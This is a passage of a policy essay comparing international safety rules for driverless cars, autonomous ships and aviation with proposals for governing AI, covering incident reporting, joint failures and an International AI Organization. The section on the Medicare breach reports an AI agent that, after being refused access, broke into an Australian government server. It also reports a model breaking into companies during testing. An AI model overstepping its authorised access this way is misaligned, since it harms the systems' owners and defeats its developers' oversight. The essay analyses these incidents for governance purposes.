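The 1958 agreement relies mainly on type approval, in which a public authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells vehicles built to it. The current text from the United Nations (2016) sets out the procedure:

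1. A manufacturer applies to one country's authority, which assesses the design and checks that the factory can produce identical copies.
2. The authority grants an approval, and the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle matches the approved design.
3. Every other state that applies the regulation must accept the approval and let the vehicle onto its market without further tests or paperwork.
4. If a state finds that the vehicles break the technical requirements, it tells the approving authority, which must get the fault corrected. Other states may ban the vehicles in the meantime. After three months, or six if no state objects to an extension, the authority must withdraw the approval of any vehicle that still does not conform.

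A member of the 1958 agreement can avoid these duties by objecting to a new regulation, announcing that it will not apply the regulation, or giving a year's notice that it will stop applying it. A state that applies the regulation may keep its own national rules, but it must accept UN approvals as an alternative. This duty concerns the sale of vehicles, so national traffic law still determines where a car may drive itself.

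Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. They have six months from 30 July 2026 to do so. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an earlier date for the rules to take effect, about a month after the vote.

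The 1998 agreement suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A state that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must put it through its own rule-making process, aim for a prompt decision and report the result. It may decide not to adopt the regulation, and it does not have to accept another state's approvals. The preamble also recognises each government's right to keep stricter rules (United Nations, 1998).

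The United States, China and Canada are not parties to the 1958 agreement, so they have no duty to accept vehicles that other countries have approved. All three were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement. The United States and China are two of the most important countries for this technology, and together had about 8,000 driverless taxis by the end of 2025.

The US government "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas the UN rules let a manufacturer argue that its system is safe. In July 2026 the US regulator instead began updating its voluntary guidance and planned to take comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs'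 *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds detail.

The US Department of Transportation has called its work on driverless vehicles part of "a race with China to out-innovate", yet both countries voted for the same rules. Their votes are only modest evidence that rivals can agree on technical rules for civilian products, because neither government had to change its law as a result.

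### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer must define the conditions in which its system will drive, including the types of road, speeds, weather and lighting. A company might, for example, restrict its driverless taxis to one city's streets and to light rain. The remaining requirements refer back to those conditions:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs procedures for managing safety from development until after the vehicles are in use, with periodic independent audits.
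- **Safety case.** It must write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.
- **Testing.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulation is a credible guide to real driving, and regulators may demand demonstrations or further tests.
- **Data recording.** Each vehicle must store safety-related data in a standard format, with protection against tampering.
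- **Monitoring.** Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and revise its analysis of the hazards.

The rules require the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the draft wording reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). They set no numerical target like aviation's one in a billion. One way to apply this standard is to model how quickly a careful driver would brake for a child who runs into the road, then check that the car does at least as well. Another is to check the car's behaviour directly, for instance whether it keeps a safe distance. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed asking manufacturers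 to explain which approach they use and how they allow for national differences.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is an advantage for driving because a fixed test can cover only a few of the situations a car will meet, and a manufacturer can tune its system to pass.

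The disadvantage is that two competent authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one and then sell its cars in every state that applies the regulation. Another state could object that the cars do not conform, but this is harder to prove when the regulation requires a reasonable level of risk than when it sets a braking distance. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's work on the Boeing 737 MAX, which shows how one authority's mistake can affect other countries. By autumn 2026 British officials had also found that some requirements in the new regulation had no procedure for assessing them.

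Regulators want monitoring to reveal problems before people are hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research that tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the records came from human drivers, and a driverless car may behave differently before it crashes. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that experience on the road will be the true test of these systems.

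### The trial phase for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for cargo ships that people operate remotely or that can control some of their own actions. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains. It aims to make these ships as safe as conventional ones, and its coverage includes navigation, communications, fire safety and rescue. The master remains responsible for the ship even when working on shore. Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and IMO's other binding rules.

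Governments wanted more experience before making the code compulsory. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation argued that nobody knew enough about remote control centres to decide whether such a centre could count as an extension of a ship's bridge. The answer affects which watchkeeping rules apply to the people who work there. For now, the code lets each flag state decide. Many developing countries also lack the technical staff to oversee autonomous ships.

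IMO therefore plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary code works in practice. The code contains only general provisions on training. Governments will write training guidance during this phase, and binding training standards will come later.

The committee intends to draft a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The code would probably become part of SOLAS, so it could bind governments that did not object. Several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. Others warned against putting the 2030 target ahead of the quality of the rules.

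In May the working group ran out of time to design the trial, so the committee left the design to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, shipowners could use the code, but governments had not yet agreed what information to collect or how to report it. The trial will produce better evidence if governments settle this before many ships are in service.

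The code leaves some legal questions open. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that a late draft defined autonomous systems as working without human assistance but also required human oversight. The two may be compatible, since a person can supervise a system without helping it, but shipowners need to know how many people the oversight will take. Friedman also asks whether a spill caused by an autonomous ship would count as pollution, because the law of the sea defines pollution as something people do. Shipowners probably could not escape liability this way, since people still choose to operate the ship and states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels. Like SOLAS, the code does not apply to warships.

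### How far aviation has got

ICAO's members were still discussing how to study AI when its Assembly met in autumn 2025. In ICAO's *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea, asked ICAO to set up a forum with other organisations, survey how aviation uses AI, start writing guidance and ask its technical panels to examine the effects in their fields. They mentioned new standards only as a possible later step, "if needed", and saw guidance as a way to align countries' practices early "without regulatory pressure".

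The United Arab Emirates focused more narrowly on regulators' own use of AI. Its ICAO paper, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Standardized and Enhanced Aviation Oversight*, proposed a seminar in 2026 and possible guidance for authorities that use AI to inspect airlines or predict risks. If regulators relied on similar AI tools, they might all miss the same faults.

These papers show that ICAO had no general guidance or binding standard on AI in mid-2025. At ICAO's usual pace, a standard begun right after the Assembly would not be ready until late 2027. Existing standards still apply to aircraft with AI on board, which need a certificate of airworthiness like any other aircraft.

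EASA, the European aviation regulator, began its work on AI with an internal task force in October 2018 and published a roadmap in February 2020, according to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025). It published its first usable guidance, for AI that assists people, in December 2021. A draft covering AI that works more closely with people followed in February 2023, and the roadmap scheduled guidance for fully autonomous systems for 2028. In November 2025 EASA published a first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding, and final rules would apply only to companies that need EASA's approval.

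### Why learned software is hard to certify

As part of certifying conventional flight software, engineers write down everything the program must do, link each part of the code to one of these requirements and run tests that exercise every part. If they find code that serves no requirement, they have to remove it or explain why it is there.

This works badly for a system that has learned its task from examples, because its behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers can write down a requirement that the system recognise runways in camera images, but they cannot point to the particular numbers that meet it. Testing every line of code proves little, because the program runs much the same calculations whether the image shows a runway or a motorway. If the developers retrain the system to correct one mistake, they may also change its answers for images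 it used to get right.

The developers could instead show it many images and count the mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one runway in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent images with no misses, because a system that missed exactly one in 10,000 would pass that test only 5 per cent of the time (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). For one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion images. Even then, they would learn little about conditions missing from the images, such as fog at an unfamiliar airport.

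Japan raised similar concerns about cars in October 2026. Some driving systems now use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing what to do. These systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce. But it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions, and people may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Difficulty finding causes would weaken accident investigations like those in aviation. Japan proposed that governments identify the main issues and then consider special requirements for these systems.

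Developers can reduce some of these difficulties by adding conventional software around the AI. For example, a simple program could reject the runway detector's answer if it conflicted with the aircraft's navigation system. This only works if there is another way to recognise a bad answer, which is much harder when one model does all the driving. In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to justify their choice of training data and check the learning process. Like the safety case for cars, this shifts part of the assessment from the finished program to how the company made it.

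### Rules for one vehicle and one task

The three fields differ most in how far they have moved from guidance to law:

| | Cars | Cargo ships | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI rules | UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Code for autonomous ships | None specific to AI |
| Legal force in early December 2026 | Regulation not yet in force; states may decline to adopt the technical regulation | Voluntary | Ordinary aircraft standards bind |
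| Time taken | About 10 years | About 9 years to the voluntary code, and 15 to the planned binding one | EASA at work since 2018; ICAO discussing a study in 2025 |
| Main method | Safety case, audits and monitoring | Safety goals and detailed rules, followed by a trial | Guidance first, according to how independently the AI acts |

Ten years may be fast enough. In The Star's *UN* (2024), a UN official in charge of the car rules pointed out that electric vehicle regulations had also been ready before the vehicles reached the market. The rules for driverless cars were ready before mass production, but thousands of driverless taxis were already carrying passengers. An AI technology that spread as fast as chatbots did would be in use worldwide long before a similar process ended.

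All three organisations were also existing institutions dealing with products that states already regulated. The vehicle forum adapted about 90 existing regulations to work for cars without a steering wheel or driver, and it already had a treaty under which states accept each other's approvals. IMO could rely on flag states and port inspectors.

The new rules also depend on the task being narrow. A regulator can assess whether a car is safe on certain roads at certain speeds and compare it with a careful driver. Governments have still argued over details. One group wanted the definition of other road users to include animals, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

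A general-purpose model has no comparable limits, because the same model may write software, answer medical questions and control a machine. If a carmaker used one in a driving system, the vehicle rules would cover how the car drove, but not a hospital's use of the same model, even if both uses shared a fault. The car rules therefore show that governments can agree on how to regulate AI in a particular product, but are little evidence that they could agree on rules for the underlying model.

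Governments are also considering changes that could make shared faults more likely even among cars. Britain has examined whether a supplier could have a driving system approved once and then sell it to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments but could put the same fault in many brands. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, so that they would not need a new approval for each model update. Companies could then correct a dangerous fault sooner, but they could send a faulty update to cars in many countries before any regulator had examined it.

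## Do joint AI failures give states a comparable reason for binding rules?

AI built into cars, medical devices and other products gives states much the same reason for binding rules as airliners did. The reason is weaker for models that companies run on their own servers, because these change too often to certify. It is weaker still for models that anyone can download, because nobody can find all the copies. National law can deal with much of the harm, so the case for a treaty depends mainly on losses to people in other countries.

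### Seven conditions

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and people use it over the internet. A downloadable model is a file that people copy to their own machines. The table compares hosted models, downloadable models and AI inside products against seven conditions that helped states accept binding rules in aviation, shipping or radio.

| Condition | Hosted models | Downloadable models | AI inside products |
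|---|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Yes, through exports |
| A state can refuse entry | Partly | Hardly | Yes |
| No state gains from another's accident | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Failure can be defined and measured | Outages yes, bad answers only partly | Partly, and many failures go unseen | Yes, for a narrow task |
| Designs stay fixed long enough to certify | No | The file does, but users alter their copies | Mostly, if updates need approval |
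| Each copy can be found and recalled | Yes | No | Yes, if owners are on a register or the product is online |
| Military use can be set apart | Partly | No | Mostly |

Harm crosses borders in two ways. A company may export a faulty product to people who chose to buy it, or its system may harm foreigners who have never dealt with the company. The second kind resembles radio interference, and the victims cannot protect themselves by choosing a better supplier.

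States can refuse entry to a car at the port, and they can also block a hosted service. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's models from other websites. Blocking a service also doesn't stop an AI agent that runs in another country from visiting public websites.

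Governments may be less willing to share reports of AI faults than of aviation faults. In peacetime, few governments gain when a neighbour's hospitals lose their software, but they may gain from knowing about the fault. A report that an AI agent found a way into a government server also shows attackers how to get in until someone repairs the server, and a spy agency might prefer to keep the discovery to itself. Reports of cracked aircraft parts rarely have this problem.

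Service outages and car collisions are easy to count, but harmful advice is harder because someone has to decide what a competent answer would have been and whether the user relied on it. Regulators also disagree about how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. Aviation's investigation rules cover near misses, while most AI laws set the threshold at actual or imminent serious harm.

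Developers often change hosted models every few weeks, sometimes without changing the name, so a certificate that took two years to obtain would describe a system that no longer existed. The released file of a downloadable model never changes, so a regulator can test exactly what the public received. But users can retrain their copies, and *Beyond Training* concludes that retraining can remove the safeguards inside a model.

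The difference between hosted and downloadable models is greatest for recalls. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds that big commercial providers already have the underlying technology for fifteen. These ratings do not cover copies on people's own computers. Matias and Zhang point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that adapted as it spread, using publicly available models that no company could have recalled.

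The older treaties exempt armed forces, and a similar exemption would be fairly easy to write for AI in cars. A company that hosts a model can run a separate copy for an army, but both copies have the same faults, so a public report about the civilian copy could expose a military weakness. If a model can be downloaded, regulators may not know that an army is using it.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had not released to the public was working on a task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

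Most of the delay in telling the government came before OpenAI sent any warning:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

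OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI explained in the email that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

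Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This incident involved one agent entering one site, so it was not a joint failure, but it is relevant because the harm crossed a border and several companies had similar incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes such incidents to faulty test environments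 that long-established cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, competing developers made the same mistake in testing their models.

### What a duty to notify would have changed

California requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

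An earlier warning would have mattered mostly because the site was still vulnerable. For about a month, a foreign company knew of a way into an Australian government server that the government did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has plainly met the three state laws' definition of a critical incident, so none of the laws would clearly have required a report. The laws also require reports to US state authorities, not to the foreign victim. The White House has also focused on domestic officials. After Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed incomplete visa applications on a live US government site, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then began designing a way for them to alert federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is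 Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

An international duty could fill this gap by requiring the developer, or its home government, to warn the country where the harm occurred. That country would also need a reliable contact to receive the warning. Under the nuclear notification convention that followed Chernobyl, each state names a contact point available at all times. A similar contact in Canberra could have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

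A duty to notify would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. Shortening that period would have required a duty to monitor agents during training and keep usable records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends specifying the data developers must preserve and covering incidents during training and internal use. It also recommends including near misses, as aviation does.

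If AI had an equivalent of aviation's investigation rules, Australia would have led an inquiry because the breach happened there, and the United States would have taken part as the developer's home country. Australian investigators would have had a right to see OpenAI's records, instead of depending on the company's account of what its agent had read. They could also have warned other governments whose sites had the same weakness. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate an earlier breach of the AI company Hugging Face, but nothing in US or EU law required it to. The Australian government has published only the recommendations of its own review and kept the findings secret.

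Matias and Zhang describe how developers quickly found incidents at other firms after OpenAI's breach of another AI company became known. Developers had evidently not looked hard enough before, and one company's disclosure prompted others to check. This is good evidence that sharing reports helps, but it does not show that sharing must be compulsory.

The breach also shows a limit of market access conditions. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Australia could not have blocked the model by refusing it market access, because it was never on sale. Australia could threaten OpenAI's other business in the country, but this would not work against a developer with no customers there.

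### Accident or misalignment?

The agent's task was harmless and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it to hack a health site, so in that sense the breach was an accident. But when the agent met an obstacle, it looked for a way around it that its makers had not authorised, which many researchers would call misalignment. The breach also involved ordinary negligence, if Thallam is right about the test environments.

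Australia's reviewers did not try to separate these causes. They recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting that covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The rules do not need to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. When an airliner crashes, investigators start work before they know whether the cause was a broken part, a mistake or a deliberate act, and they alert the security authorities if they suspect sabotage. If companies had to report only accidents, a company could avoid reporting an event by classifying it as something else when it knew least about the cause.

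When the argument from aviation uses incidents as evidence, it needs to distinguish failures that good alignment would prevent from those it would not, because the argument is aimed at people who expect alignment to be easy. They could reasonably reply that a well-aligned agent would have stopped when the health institute refused it access, so the Medicare breach is a problem they expect developers to solve. Outages, corrupted updates and unintentional misreadings of unusual data are better evidence, because good alignment would not prevent them.

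### The case for national measures

A government can protect its own people from foreign AI without a treaty. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Australia and the EU can regulate US companies because those companies want customers there.

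Liability law can also apply to foreign makers. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can usually claim from an importer or representative inside it.

Users can protect themselves through contracts and their own precautions. A hospital can require its supplier to give notice of updates, test each update before using it, pay a second supplier, and train staff to work without the software for a day. These measures protect against many causes of failure, and the hospital can introduce them long before a hundred governments agree on binding rules.

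Developers also have their own reasons to avoid failures. OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o within days, without waiting for a regulator. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from the US company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Competitors could see that a poor safety record might lose them their permits and funding.

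Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, defend a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They favour improving resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, because nobody can predict which harms will matter most. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger cyber defences and more competition. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, meaning efforts to limit who has powerful models, partly because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and create single points of failure.

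Much of this is persuasive, and it is a strong argument against a treaty that restricted who could build AI. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report accidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome domestically. Resilience also depends on information that may be in another country. Services Australia could have repaired its site sooner only if someone had told it about the weakness.

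If adoption is slow, as they expect, governments will have time to learn from small failures. Agents may be a partial exception. About half of the downloaded agent tools that Matias and Zhang describe were meant for unconstrained environments, and many were for finance and business. Downloads are only weak evidence of use in critical work, but they show how fast agents can spread before regulators know where agents are being used.

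### Losses that national measures leave out

Contracts protect only the people who sign them, and only up to a limit. After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Passengers who missed a funeral and patients who lost an appointment typically had no contract with CrowdStrike.

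Product liability law also excludes much of this loss. The new EU rules cover death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a day without sales. They also exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some downloadable models. An outage that delayed ten million people by an hour each could therefore do enormous harm but lead to very few successful claims.

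Even a user with good contracts may choose a system that makes joint failures worse. Suppose ten banks can either all use the same popular model, which fails on 1 per cent of days, or each use a different one that fails on 2 per cent of days, independently of the others. A bank loses €1 million each day its model fails. When one bank's model fails, its customers can go elsewhere, but this becomes harder as more banks are affected at once. Assume the daily harm to outsiders is €1 million times the square of the number of banks affected, so one failure costs outsiders €1 million and ten on the same day cost them €100 million.

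Nine banks already use the popular model. The tenth bank's expected loss is €10,000 a day if it uses that model too and €20,000 a day if it uses a different one, so it joins them. Its choice reduces its own expected loss by €10,000 a day but raises the expected harm to outsiders by about €166,000 a day, from about €834,000 to €1 million.

A competent national regulator could correct this by requiring the bank to use a different model, or by charging it for the extra risk. But if 95 per cent of the outsiders lived abroad, a government that counted only losses at home would see about €8,300 a day of extra harm, less than the bank saves, and would have no reason to interfere. Every country could regulate sensibly by its own standards and still leave too much joint risk. This cooperation problem is the best argument for going beyond national law.

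The numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but Cecchetti and colleagues describe several of the same conditions in finance. AI developers mostly fall outside the authority of financial supervisors, and current rules focus on protecting individuals from harm and firms from legal liability. A failed AI system in an electricity grid could stop digital payments and cause a financial crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues want users and providers to bear more of the risk and consider international cooperation necessary.

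States can cooperate without a treaty. The Basel Committee's standards for bank capital have no legal force of their own, yet most large financial centres have put them into national law. But banking supervisors know one another and regulate a fairly small number of institutions that need access to foreign markets. A voluntary agreement is less likely to cover an AI developer in a country that has no AI regulator and no wish to attract foreign customers.

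Some protections are missing because national law is unfinished. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including compulsory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems, safeguards for irreversible releases, and redress for victims. Parliament could fill most of these alone, but it could not compel a foreign developer with no British business to hand over its records, or oblige another government to do so.

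### Could common rules make joint failures worse?

Common rules might make AI systems more likely to fail together, which is the problem they are supposed to control. Meeting a detailed standard costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so small developers may leave the market. The remaining developers will train their models to pass the same official tests and may neglect the same things. Buyers who see a certificate may stop doing their own checks. Under worldwide rules, a flaw that the tests miss could appear everywhere, whereas national rules might confine it to one country.

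Suppose five AI models each serve 20 hospitals, and each model fails on 2 per cent of days, independently of the others. At least half of the 100 hospitals lose AI on the same day only if three or more models fail, which happens about once in 35 years. A strict new standard then forces three of the models out of the market and halves the failure rate of the other two, so that each serves 50 hospitals and fails on 1 per cent of days. The average number of hospitals without AI on a given day falls from two to one. But the failure of either model now leaves half of the hospitals without AI, and at least one of the two fails on about one day in 50. To bring this back to once in 35 years, the failure rate of each remaining model would have to fall by a further factor of more than 250.

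The example exaggerates the loss if the original five models already shared many of their mistakes, as tests of real models suggest. It also assumes that the standard doesn't change the hospitals' emergency plans. But it shows how a regulator could improve every model on the market and still make the worst days more common.

Evidence from the web technology industry suggests that binding rules can concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising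 suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

Bank rules before the 2008 financial crisis are a worse precedent. Regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings, and three agencies supplied most of the ratings. Many banks bought similar mortgage securities that the agencies had rated too generously, and lost money on them at the same time. Banks had other reasons to buy these securities, so the rules were only part of the cause. Neither case involves AI, and no study has directly measured whether common AI rules would make models fail together more often.

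Uniformity sometimes makes a system safe. The two crews in the Überlingen collision died because they followed different rules about which instructions to obey. The objection to uniformity is therefore much stronger against rules that make systems internally alike than against rules about the signals they exchange.

One reply is to regulate outcomes and let developers choose the design. Aviation's guidance on single failures partly works this way. It leads designers to fit dissimilar backups, though no treaty specifies which ones. Outcome rules are less helpful if every developer faces the same fixed test, because developers may all learn to pass it the same way. Regulators would need to vary the tests and keep some secret.

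Another option is to require diversity or a fallback in critical services. Buying from two suppliers may not be enough, because models from competing companies often share mistakes. Gradient Institute recommends checks that use different methods, such as human review, conventional rule-based software or models with a different training history. A fallback that uses no AI gives the best protection against shared mistakes, but it costs money every year, and staff lose skills they rarely practise.

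Regulators could also limit how much a critical service depends on one supplier. The EU already requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function, and its authorities oversee the suppliers that the sector relies on most. A hard cap on market share would be cruder, because if the next best model were much less reliable, the cap could prevent a rare joint failure but cause many ordinary ones.

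These replies answer the objection well enough for some rules but not others. A duty to report faults favours no particular design and should, if anything, help users of different systems learn from one another. But a worldwide licence that only a few general-purpose models could obtain would be very hard to defend unless it also required alternatives.

### Which joint failures fit which reason

The accident rationale fits a fault that one maker can identify and correct in many copies. The clearest example is defective driving software in exported cars, followed by a bad update to a hosted model that hospitals or power companies use for critical work. The maker knows more about the fault than its foreign customers do and may prefer not to disclose it. A duty to warn them would therefore give them information they cannot easily get themselves. The same rationale supports notification and investigation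 of intrusions by AI agents, even though regulators could not certify each agent in advance.

Interoperability is a better reason for rules about outages and about agents that react to one another. If models accept requests in a common format, a hospital can more easily switch to another supplier when its usual one fails. Agents from different companies also need a shared way to identify themselves and to recognise an instruction to pause. Voluntary standards may be enough for the formats, because companies gain by adopting them. Pausing may need a legal duty, because the last trader to stop selling in a falling market gets rid of its shares while others hold theirs.

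Neither reason fits separately built models that give the same wrong answer. There may be no defective part, no single maker to notify and no corrected version to install, and forcing the models to meet a common standard could make them more alike. Nor does either reason fit when many employers reject the same applicant because their algorithms value the same traits. Hospitals, banks and employers can deal with these failures better by keeping different ways of making important decisions, which national regulators can require.

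Downloadable AI models do not fit the recall approach either, even when the fault is accidental. States could still agree to publish warnings, as they do about dangerous products whose owners are unknown. But a warning reaches only the people who look for it, and a copy that someone installed and forgot would keep running with the fault.

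## How would an aviation-style regime for AI work?

The fullest proposal, set out by Trager and colleagues in 2023, is for an International AI Organization (IAIO) whose auditors would judge whether each country regulates AI properly. Countries that passed would refuse AI products from countries that failed. The regime would cover only civilian AI, mainly the most capable general-purpose models. No group of states had created the IAIO by December 2026.

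### The International AI Organization

The design has five parts:

1. States agree on minimum standards, which the IAIO drafts with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO audits the state's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them. It certifies states that pass, but does not certify companies.
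4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export specialised chips to those states.
5. The IAIO can make these bans a condition of certification, so that a state that keeps trading with uncertified ones loses its own certificate.

The fifth part goes further than aviation, where ICAO audits states but lets each government decide whether to act on the results. If every member already has the ban in its law, no government has to volunteer to punish a rule-breaker, and a government that wants to avoid enforcement has to make the political effort. Trager and colleagues concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could drop the condition.

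The IAIO might not need a treaty. Its founders could create it as a private non-profit body, and states would follow its standards to keep their trade. The standards would not be legally binding, because a state could lawfully ignore them and accept the loss of trade. The Financial Action Task Force already works like this. It lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

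Under the proposal, the standards could begin with three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 calculations, and another to operate as a company that trains such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

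### One faulty model, from report to recall

Suppose a company in Country A hosts a model that hospitals in 40 countries use to summarise patients' records. An update makes the model leave out some drug allergies. Trager and colleagues concentrate on licensing and certification, so the reporting steps in this example come from aviation:

1. A hospital in Country B notices a missing allergy and tells its national regulator.
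2. B's regulator warns A's regulator, which licensed the model and can demand the developer's records. The IAIO passes the warning to all other certified states.
3. A's regulator confirms the fault and orders the company to restore the previous version. This corrects every copy on the company's servers.
4. Regulators in all 40 countries tell hospitals to recheck the summaries they made after the update.
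5. A's regulator publishes its findings, and the IAIO considers whether to change a standard.

If A's regulator ignored the warning, other countries could block the model immediately under their own laws. The IAIO could also audit A and withdraw its certificate. Every AI company in A would then lose foreign customers, even those whose models worked perfectly, so they would all have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

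Decertification is too slow and too blunt for an emergency. After the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator in 2021, the regulator took more than two years to regain its status. For a single fault, most of the benefit would come from exchanging warnings, which states could arrange without the import bans. The bans would matter more for a state that repeatedly failed to pass on warnings or supervise its developers.

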